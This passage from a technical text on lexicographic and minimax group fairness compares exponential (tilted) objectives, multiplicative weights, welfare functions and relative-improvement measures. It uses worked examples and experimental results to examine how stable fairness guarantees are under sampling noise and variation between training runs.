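The two largest losses converge even on unstable sets. Each ends at most ln(K)/c above its target, which at c = 100 is 0.011 for three groups and 0.03 for twenty. The bound holds because the lexicographic optimum can serve as h′ at both positions. The first position imposes no condition, and the optimum meets the condition at the second because no model has a smaller largest loss. From the third position on, the argument can fail. In the example with g = 0.002 and c = 100, the optimum's second loss is 0.5 and the minimizer's is 0.445, so the optimum does worse at an earlier position and cannot serve as h′ at the third.

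Convergence from the third position on can be arbitrarily slow, even on a single line segment. Abernethy and colleagues give the example of the segment between the loss vectors (1 − ε, 1 − ε, 0) and (1, 1/3, 1/3). The first is the lexicographic optimum, but the minimizer stays at the second until c is large enough for the difference of ε in the largest loss to matter.

This worst case requires an extremely small ε. For the minimizer to stay at the wrong end until c reaches 100, ε must be about 4 × 10⁻³⁰, far smaller than any difference between two error rates in a real data set. In the three-group example, the third loss is roughly ln(1/(2g))/c for large c, so halving the gap g adds only about 0.7/c to the loss. Even if the gap is one mistake in a million, c = 1,300 reduces the third loss to about 0.01. The level-by-level search needed a tolerance of 0.00000002 to achieve the same result.

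### Failure on unstable sets

On an unstable set, raising c may never help. Abernethy and colleagues prove this for the two-segment path with at least eight groups. At the optimum, the last group's loss is 0 and every other group's loss is 0.5. Just beyond the corner of the path, the first group's loss rises by 1/c, each middle group's loss falls by 1/(2c), and the last group's loss is 0.25.

In units of exp(0.5c), the first group's term grows by 1.72, and the six middle groups' terms shrink by 0.39 each, or 2.36 in total. This reduction is more than the sum of the first group's increase and the last group's term, which is at most 0.37 when c is at least 4. So for all such c, the minimizer lies beyond the corner and the last group's loss is 0.25 instead of 0.

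On the same path with only three groups, the exponential objective finds the optimum at every c, because the single middle group's gain is too small to offset the first group's loss. A level-by-level search with any positive tolerance could still miss the optimum, because it accepts a small harm at level 1 regardless of how much the other groups gain.

The smooth objective does worse on the curved convex set, even with three groups. The lexicographic optimum there is (0.5, 0.5, 0), but the minimizer's loss on C is 0.23 at c = 10, 0.44 at c = 100 and 0.49 at c = 1,000. Raising c moves the model away from that optimum, just as reducing the slack did in the level-by-level search.

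### How accurately the learner must minimize

The convergence theorem also covers models that only nearly minimize the sum. With losses between 0 and 1, the sum must be less than 1 above its minimum. This is very strict, since the minimum is about 5.3 × 10²¹ in the three-group example with g = 0.002 and c = 100.

Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, too few to measure such a difference. At c = 100, the computed sum is the same for losses of (0.5, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0), although the second model makes no mistakes on the last group. Taking the logarithm of the sum avoids overflow but doesn't recover the lost digits. Bounding the largest loss requires less precision, because an error of up to half the largest term weakens the bound by only ln(2)/c.

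### Multiplicative weights

Training with the exponential objective amounts to ordinary training with group weights that change as the model changes. A small change in Lₖ, the current model's loss on group k, affects the objective in proportion to exp(c · Lₖ), so this factor acts as the group's weight. In the three-group example with c = 10, A has about 86% of the total weight at the best model, although the learner can hardly reduce the errors on A.

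*Multiplicative weights* is a standard algorithm that sets such weights from past losses. Unlike the auditor in the algorithm by Diana and colleagues, which puts its whole budget on one set of groups, it gives every group some weight. Each round has three steps:

1. Add up each group's losses over all the classifiers chosen so far.
2. Weight each group by the exponential of its total times a learning rate.
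3. Add the classifier with the smallest weighted loss.

The result is a classifier drawn uniformly at random from all the chosen classifiers. With a constant learning rate, it can fail to approach the lexicographic optimum. Umar Syed showed this in a 2010 thesis, using a family of problems with three groups and four classifiers.

Abernethy and colleagues repair the algorithm by using a learning rate of c/t in round t. Multiplying the total loss by c/t gives c times the average loss, so the weights are exactly those of the exponential objective for the current mixture. The algorithm is then the Frank–Wolfe method, which minimizes a smooth convex function by repeatedly mixing in the best single option.

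In the three-group example with g = 0.002 and c = 10, the first round gives all groups equal weight and adds h₁. The second round adds h₂ because B now has a much higher loss than C. Over the first six rounds, the share of h₂ is 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The algorithm adds h₁ whenever the share is above 0.495 and h₂ whenever it is below, so the share converges to 0.495.

After T rounds, the logarithm of the sum, divided by c, is above its minimum by at most a constant times c · log(T)/T. The algorithm therefore approaches the exponential minimizer for a fixed c, and it approaches the lexicographic optimum of a polytope only if c also grows. Using a constant learning rate η is like setting c = η · t in round t, which makes the bound after T rounds a constant times η · log(T), and this doesn't shrink as T grows.

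Under this bound, a large c can also require a very large number of rounds. If the constant is 1, meeting the strict accuracy condition at c = 100 in the three-group example takes more than 10²⁷ rounds, though the actual mixture may settle much sooner.

### Tilted training

Machine learning researchers call the same objective *tilted* loss. In *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) average the exponentials, take the logarithm and divide by the tilt t, which corresponds to c. Neither the logarithm nor the division changes which model is best. They prove that, for a class of models that includes linear and logistic regression, the best model's largest loss never rises and its average loss never falls as t increases from zero.

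The basic version tilts the losses of individual examples, which makes no difference when the objective is an error rate. If each loss is 0 or 1, the average of exp(t × loss) is 1 + (exp(t) − 1) × the overall error rate, so minimizing it minimizes the overall error rate. To protect groups, the learner must first average the losses within each group and then tilt those averages.

The group version by Li and colleagues also multiplies each term by the group's size. A group with 5% of the data then needs a loss 2.3/t higher than a group with 50% to contribute an equal term. This gap is 23 percentage points at t = 10 and 2.3 points at t = 100. Leaving out the sizes, as the plain sum does, makes every group count equally.

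Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, drop the logarithm when data arrive one example at a time. With a single example, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves the ordinary, untilted loss. Dropping it keeps the tilt, but the training steps then grow exponentially with the loss unless the learner scales them down.

Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) ran a direct test in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*. They trained image classifiers on Waterbirds, which tests whether a model recognizes birds or relies on the background, and tilted the losses of the data set's four groups. The table shows their accuracies converted to error rates, averaged over three runs.

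| Tilt | Worst-group error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| None (average loss) | 23.8% | 9.0% |
| Weak | 19.2% | 6.7% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 6.4% |
| Strong | 17.6% | 6.7% |
| Maximal (largest loss only) | 20.3% | 6.9% |

The strong tilt had a significantly lower worst-group error than no tilt. Its advantage over the maximal tilt was within the variation between runs, so the experiment supports using some tilt but doesn't show that a moderate tilt is best. Average error also fell. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Li and colleagues, which concerns the average over the training data, because the test data has a different mix of groups.

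The maximal tilt was also at a practical disadvantage because the smallest group has only 56 of the 4,795 training images, and about a fifth of the 128-image batches contained none of them. In those batches, the method concentrated on the worst group present. Hanselle and colleagues recomputed the tilt for every batch to keep the weights equally concentrated, so their settings do not correspond to fixed values of c.

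### Welfare functions

Economists used these objectives long before machine learning researchers did. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, compare three families that range from the average to the worst-off. One is the Kolm function, which for losses is the logarithm of the average of exp(c × loss), divided by c. Its value is the equal loss that would be as bad as the actual unequal losses. *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024) uses this interpretation for travel distances. At c = 10 and g = 0.002, h₁ is as bad as a loss of 0.46 for every group, and the even draw is as bad as a loss of 0.41 for every group.

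The Kolm function makes it much easier to carry a result from the sample to the population. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that its value never changes by more than the largest change in any input. If β is the largest sampling error in any group loss, a tolerance of α on the sample therefore becomes α + 2β in the population, as it does for minimax fairness. The function has no levels across which error could build up, and it does not require choosing slacks.

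The second family consists of power means, which respond to ratios instead of differences. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) applies them directly to group losses and calls the result *malfare*. The learner minimizes a weighted average of the losses raised to a power q of at least 1. This objective is the weighted average loss when q = 1 and approaches minimax as q grows.

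Network engineers use a related family of objectives for utilities, called *α-fairness*. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the standard form, in which a utility x contributes x^(1 − α)/(1 − α) to the objective, or ln(x) when α = 1. Setting α = 0 gives the total utility, and a large α gives priority to the smallest utility.

Cousins stresses that minimizing malfare is not equivalent to maximizing welfare after replacing each loss with an accuracy. Suppose two equally weighted groups have error rates of 1% and 2%. With q = 3, a small reduction in the second group's error rate lowers malfare four times as much as an equal reduction in the first's. The groups' accuracies are 99% and 98%, and with α = 3, a small gain in the second group's accuracy raises welfare only about 3% more than an equal gain in the first's. Welfare functions can also be hard to estimate when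 a utility is near zero, because a small error there greatly changes its logarithm. Cousins proves that malfare avoids this problem and gives sample sizes that hold for every power q at once.

Power means approach the lexicographic rule in the same way as the exponential sum, because L^q equals exp(q · ln L). Repeating the comparison above with equally weighted powers bounds the k-th largest loss in relative terms. It is at most (K − k + 1)^(1/q) times the k-th largest loss of any model that does no worse at the earlier positions. For three groups and q = 10, the largest loss is at most 12% above the minimax loss.

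The third family, Gini functions, gives each position in the sorted losses a fixed weight. If the weights on the three sorted losses are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the best p in the three-group example is exactly 0.5 for every gap between −0.045 and 0.045. Within that range, the choice is more stable than under the exponential objective at c = 10, but it jumps to h₁ once the gap exceeds 0.045. Fixed weights therefore move the jump, as a threshold does, while the exponential objective makes the change gradual.

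Recent work uses these families beyond ordinary classification. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) applies α-fairness both within and across groups when training a model for the decisions based on its predictions. *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization* (2026) uses a power mean to choose which inputs a model receives.

### Choosing c without a guarantee for each position

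The comparison with h′ gives one way to choose c. At the first position, the harm to the worst-off group is at most ln(K)/c, so a team that tolerates a harm of at most 0.05 can set c = ln(K)/0.05, which is about 22 for three groups and 60 for twenty. Setting c = 22 also keeps p stable when the gap is small. In the three-group example, p is 0.46 when g = 0.002 and 0.54 when g = −0.002.

Tuning c on validation data is more common. Li and colleagues tried eight positive tilts from 0.1 to 200. But if a team picks the value with the smallest worst-group loss, the choice can depend on noise in a small group. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) shows this risk in other methods for learning across groups. With 260 training points, tuning one of them for worst-group loss sometimes gave a larger worst-group loss than tuning for total loss.

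However the team chooses c, it gives up a separate guarantee for each position in the ordering. Under the naive definition, the second-largest loss is guaranteed to be within α of a stated number, but the value of the exponential objective doesn't provide this guarantee. At c = 10, h₁, with losses of (0.5, 0.5, 0), has the same objective value as a model with losses of about (0.57, 0, 0), so that value alone doesn't show whether one group or two bear the errors.

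The minimizer satisfies the trade-off condition, but at c = 10 with three groups the tolerance is 0.11 at the first position and 0.07 at the second. In the example, the minimizer's largest loss is only 0.001 above the minimax loss, so the general bound can be far too loose. The bound also assumes the learner has found the minimizer, which nobody can usually verify for a neural network.

Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, similarly object that minimax training and related objectives yield Pareto-optimal models, but their effect on any particular fairness measure is hard to predict. They instead train with a weighted sum of group losses and adjust the weights to improve a measure the user chooses. This gives direct control over that measure, but the user still has to decide which one matters.

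A team that prefers the exponential objective can still publish the finished model's sorted losses and audit the model against the trade-off condition. If the audit finds a better model, people can see which group would gain from switching and by how much, which they could not tell from the sum alone.

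## Evidence from trained classifiers

The examples so far use classifiers built to make a rule fail. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains classifiers to a lexicographic definition and measures how their sorted losses change across samples or random seeds. The lexicographic paper by Diana and colleagues is theoretical, and its stated contributions are definitions, algorithms and a generalization theorem. Han and colleagues define a leximin version of their own criterion but leave computing it efficiently to future work.

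The evidence is therefore indirect. Most of it comes from minimax training, which is level 1 of the lexicographic rule, and some comes from tests of other fairness criteria.

### When ordinary training is already lexifair

The instability requires a conflict between groups. In the three-group example, the learner can lower B's loss only by raising C's. A classifier that could tell the groups apart would avoid this by using h₂ for B and h₁ for A and C, which gives losses of (0.5, 0, 0). At g = −0.002 it would use h₂ for A too, which would lower A's loss to 0.498 and still leave B and C with no errors.

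Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* Empirical risk minimization is ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss over everyone. They assume that the groups don't overlap, that the features reveal each person's group, and that the model class allows any combination of one model for one group and another model for the rest. Ordinary training then gives every group the lowest loss that any model in the class achieves for it. Otherwise, switching some group to a better model would lower the average loss, which is already at its minimum.

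A model that minimizes every group's loss at once is lexifair, and in this case even the naive definition is stable. No other model has a smaller loss at any position in the sorted list of group losses, so slack at level 1 cannot change the later targets. The targets are the groups' separate minimum losses in sorted order, and an error of β in the group losses moves each target by at most β.

Singh and colleagues tested the prediction for the worst-off group on 36 combinations of data set and grouping, using five types of model and including group membership as a feature. On held-out data, worst-group accuracy under ordinary training was, on average, at most one percentage point lower than under minimax training for every type of model. For neural networks and linear support vector machines, minimax training was more than a point worse. Singh and colleagues suspect that the minimax algorithm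 has trouble optimizing neural networks.

These averages could hide large differences on individual data sets. The experiments also measured only the largest group loss, although the theorem covers every position.

The theorem does not help when the law forbids using group membership and the other features do not reveal it. If groups overlap, Singh and colleagues suggest replacing them with their intersections, such as Black women, but these groups are smaller and harder to measure.

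Groups defined partly by the correct answer, such as "women with high incomes" when the task is to predict income, are another exception. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) point this out in *OxonFair*, which presents a toolkit for enforcing fairness. A classifier cannot use membership of such a group, because knowing it would require knowing the answer.

### What minimax training leaves undecided

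When groups do conflict, the later levels matter only if minimax training leaves more than one model to choose from. In their minimax paper, Diana and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict violent crime in 1,594 US communities, grouped by race. The minimax model had nearly equal errors on three groups and a slightly lower error on mostly white communities. They also trained a regression on hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, grouped by season. Spring and summer shared the largest error, while autumn and winter had lower errors.

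Diana and colleagues expect such ties. If one group alone has the largest loss, the learner can usually lower that loss by raising another group's, until a second group's loss is just as large. The three-group example is unusual because no model has a loss below 0.5 on A when g is positive.

In regression, there can be only one minimax model if every group's loss is strictly convex in the model's parameters. If there were two, averaging their parameters would give each group a loss strictly below the average of its two losses, so the averaged model would have a smaller largest loss than either. A unique minimax model is automatically lexifair. Han and colleagues prove a related result, that with a strictly convex loss a model is Pareto optimal unless another model is better for every group.

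The condition is easy to violate. Diana and colleagues included group labels among the features, and the coefficient on the label "winter" does not affect the loss in summer. The one-parameter regression example showed that even a unique minimax model can be sensitive to slack.

Diana and colleagues used COMPAS, a data set of arrest records from Broward County, Florida, to predict whether 4,904 people would reoffend within two years. The minimax model's training error rates ranged from about 0.295 to 0.325 across groups defined by race and sex. A method that equalized the error rates raised all of them to between 0.38 and 0.39.

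The narrow range describes only one model, but the instability depends on the remaining groups' losses under other models with almost the same largest loss. An experimenter could measure this by slightly raising the cap on the largest loss, minimizing the second-largest loss again, and recording the change in the third-largest.

The nearest existing measurement uses false positive rates on COMPAS. Diana and colleagues achieved a lowest overall error of 0.44 when they capped every group's false positive rate at 0, and 0.39 when they raised the cap to 0.05. Overall error fell by about one point per point of slack, whereas in the three-group example with g = 0.002, slack at the minimum can move the third loss by 250 points per point. The comparison is reassuring but loose, because overall error averages over the groups and can stay almost constant while errors move from one group to another.

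### From training data to new data

The minimax paper also compares training errors with errors on new data. In its bicycle experiment, which held out a quarter of the data, the two were nearly identical for all four seasons, each covering about 2,200 hours.

A larger experiment classified 50,790 network connections as legitimate or as attacks and divided them into three groups by communication protocol. The group with the highest error rate was TCP on the training data (0.0022) but ICMP on the held-out data (0.0029).

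This agrees with the theory, in which the largest loss is stable even if the group that has it changes. The difference of 0.0007 is also too small to interpret, because an error rate of 0.0029 would have a standard error of about 0.0005 even if all of the roughly 12,700 connections in a quarter of the data belonged to one group. The change of worst group would matter only if it led the learner to choose a different model.

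More flexible models can generalize much worse. Delaney and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on Adult, a census data set for predicting high incomes, with four groups defined by sex and actual income. The table shows their accuracies as error rates.

| Method | Worst group, training | Worst group, validation | Worst group, test | Everyone, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.7% | 41.2% | 40.4% | 13.4% |
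| Minimax training | 14.8% | 23.8% | 22.1% | 15.9% |
| OxonFair | – | 20.9% | 19.5% | 15.4% |

Minimax training nearly halved the worst group's test error, but that error was still 7.3 percentage points higher than the group's training error, so the uniform error β must be about 0.073 or more. With four levels, the population guarantee for convex lexifairness would add at least 2 · 4 · 0.073, or about 0.58, to the tolerance, so the guarantee is nearly useless for this model.

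OxonFair avoids much of the gap. It takes a trained classifier and chooses a separate decision threshold for each sex, using validation data that the classifier was not trained on. Its worst-group error differed by only 1.4 points between validation and test data. The search covers only a few thresholds, so it can fit much less noise than training a whole model can. These are single figures without error bars, so the 2.6-point difference on the test data between OxonFair and minimax training may be partly due to chance.

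In the extreme case, a model makes no errors on its training data, so those data contain no information about its fairness. Delaney and colleagues used Fairlearn, another toolkit, to equalize groups' true positive rates, a different criterion from lexifairness. Three tree-based models made no errors on their training data, so the gaps in true positive rates were zero there, but on test data they were between 7.5 and 11.8 percentage points.

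A model that makes no training errors also satisfies every lexicographic definition on the training sample, even at zero tolerance, because its loss on every group is zero. It may still treat the groups unevenly on new data. For such models, measuring losses on held-out data matters more than choosing a better definition.

### Variation between runs

Test results can vary between runs on the same data, as they did in the earlier speech-recognition experiment. That experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much a fairness rule adds to the variation.

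Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022) report the variation for minimax training itself in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*. In federated learning, many organizations (clients) train one model together without sharing their data. The experiments below use two image data sets, treat each of the ten image categories as a group, and repeat every run three times.

Their main method gives each group one weight, based on its loss across all clients. A variant gives each group a separate weight at each client, so each weight depends on less data. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the worst group's test loss over the three runs when every client has images from every group.

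| Data set | Clients | One weight per group | Separate weights at each client |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 10 | 0.310 ± 0.005 | 0.316 ± 0.092 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 40 | 0.307 ± 0.010 | 0.346 ± 0.081 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 10 | 0.352 ± 0.020 | 0.358 ± 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 40 | 0.351 ± 0.002 | 0.381 ± 0.004 |

In the first row, the two methods have almost the same average loss, but the variant's standard deviation is about 18 times as large. A practitioner trains and uses only one model, so the average alone would be misleading. The pattern doesn't hold for CIFAR-10, and a standard deviation from three runs is very imprecise. The experiment suggests that splitting the data behind the group weights can make training less stable, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

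Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2025) ran far more repetitions. Their method, *M2FGB*, applies minimax training to gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding small decision trees one at a time. After each tree, the method shifts weight towards the groups with the largest losses. They tested it on four data sets with four or eight groups each and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions.

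On training data from a Brazilian national exam, M2FGB raised the worst group's true positive rate to nearly 0.75, while ordinary boosting never got above 0.5. On test data, M2FGB generally matched or beat the other methods in both accuracy and the worst group's true positive rate.

The confidence intervals around these averages are narrow, but they don't describe the variation between single runs. With 1,000 independent repetitions, a 95% interval of ±0.1 percentage points around the average corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.6 points for one run. The smallest data set has 1,000 people, a fifth of them in the test set, so a typical group has about 50 test members. For a group of that size, an error rate of 0.3 has a standard error of 6.5 points.

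A regression on the exam data shows how tuning can go wrong. Pereira and colleagues varied the importance of the worst group's error when choosing the model's settings on validation data. Giving it more importance only increased that group's error on the test data. They suggest that the models failed to generalize for a small group. (The paper defines the weight in two opposite ways, and this reading follows the one that fits its discussion of the results.)

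Training time may help explain why repeated minimax experiments are rare. In the same study, the minimax algorithm by Diana and colleagues took 12 to 42 times as long to train as ordinary boosting, and M2FGB took 2 to 4 times as long. A lexicographic learner would have to solve such a problem at every level.

### Sampling error and the size of real gaps

Even a fixed model's losses are uncertain when the test set is small. The table gives the standard error for an error rate of 0.5, and for the difference in error rates between two separate groups of the same size.

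| Members of each group | One group's error rate | Difference between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |

The gaps between groups in the experiments above are often no larger than this. The COMPAS error rates under minimax training differed by at most 0.03. If a quarter of the 4,904 people formed a test set and split evenly into two groups, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.026. Two groups whose true error rates differ by 0.03 would then appear in the wrong order in about 13% of test sets. If the true difference were 0.01, the order would be wrong in about 35%.

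Smaller groups are common in practice. In another COMPAS experiment, Delaney and colleagues had only 350 people in the test set who were neither African American nor Caucasian, and they describe most fairness measures in that experiment as unstable. They limited the gap in true positive rates to 2.5 percentage points in training, but it was 10.5 points on the test set. Sampling noise explains only part of this difference, because the method also had to predict each person's race.

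The lexicographic choice, however, depends on comparing two models on the same group, and this comparison can be much more accurate because it uses the same people to test both models.

The standard error of the measured gap depends on how often one model is right and the other wrong. If this happens for a share d of the group's m members, the standard error is about the square root of d/m when the gap is small. The table applies this to h₁ and h₂ in the three-group example, with 1,000 members of A and a true gap of 0.002 in favor of h₁.

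| Share of A on which exactly one classifier is right | Standard error of the gap | Samples in which h₂ looks better | Samples with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (independent mistakes) | 0.022 | 46% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 0.007 | 36% | 5% |
| 0.002 (h₂ repeats every mistake of h₁) | 0.001 | 0% | 14% |

The earlier calculation assumed independent mistakes, which makes the wrong choice especially likely. Two classifiers trained on the same data may make many of the same mistakes, particularly on cases hard for any model. In the last row, h₂ never looks better than h₁, but the exact rule would still use the even draw if they tied.

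Reversals are still common in the middle row, where the classifiers differ on only one person in twenty. A team choosing between two finished models should therefore count how often exactly one of them is wrong about a member of the worst group, which separate error bars for the two error rates don't show.

The data may also contain deliberate errors. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (2023) argues informally that minimax fairness gives no useful protection against an attacker if one group is small enough. An attacker who controls 1% of the training data can force a high error rate on a group that makes up about 1% of it. More data doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same.

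### Comparing shares of the possible improvement

Instead of raw losses, Han and colleagues compare each group's share of the possible improvement over a simple baseline. For a model h, this *relative improvement* is

(baseline loss − loss under h) / (baseline loss − lowest possible loss for the group).

A group's lowest possible loss is the smallest loss any model in the class achieves for that group alone. One minus this ratio is the group's missed share, which can replace the group loss in the lexicographic rule.

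Han and colleagues used data from a 2018 US survey to measure how much the possible improvement differs between groups when predicting full-time workers' incomes. They examined 400 cases, one for each combination of state, grouping (by sex or race), and one of four features, such as age or education. In 26% of the cases, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's. The two were within 25% of each other in only 27% of the cases.

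Relative improvement also removes the jump in the three-group example. Suppose the baseline loss is 0.6 on A and 0.5 on B and C. With g = 0.002, the missed shares are

- A: 0.02p
- B: 1 − p
- C: p

The largest share is smallest at p = 0.5. This remains the best choice if g is 0 or −0.002, because A's missed share is at most 0.02 in every case. Under raw losses, A always came first or tied for first, although the learner could barely reduce its loss. Subtracting each group's lowest possible loss moves A to last place, so the choice of model depends on the conflict between B and C. Minimizing the largest regret has the same effect here, since regret subtracts the same quantity.

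This does not make the lexicographic rule stable in general. Suppose the learner chooses p between 0 and 1, and A and B are in direct conflict, so that missed improvement can be moved freely between them but their missed shares always add up to 1 + 0.002p. C misses a share of 0.4 · (1 − p). The rule chooses p = 0, where A and B each miss 0.5 and C misses 0.4. If the sum were 1 + 0.002 · (1 − p) instead, the rule would choose p = 1, and C would miss nothing. A learner that used the first sum when the second was correct would exceed the third target by 0.4. The approximate definitions are therefore still necessary, whichever quantity the rule compares.

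Relative improvement can also magnify noise. An error of 0.002 in a group's measured loss changes its share by 0.1 if that loss could fall by at most 0.02, but by only 0.01 if it could fall by 0.2. The convergence theorem by Han and colleagues bounds the error in the smallest share by a constant times the sampling error, divided by the maximum possible improvement of the group with the least room to improve.

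The theorem also requires the sampling error to be less than a quarter of that improvement. If the smallest possible improvement is 0.02, the losses of all models must be accurate to within 0.005. For error rates near 0.5, 0.005 is only one standard error for a single model tested on 10,000 people, so the groups would have to be considerably larger for the theorem to apply.

The theorem covers only the smallest relative improvement, which corresponds to level 1. The leximin refinement is meant for three or more groups, but all 400 survey cases have two groups.
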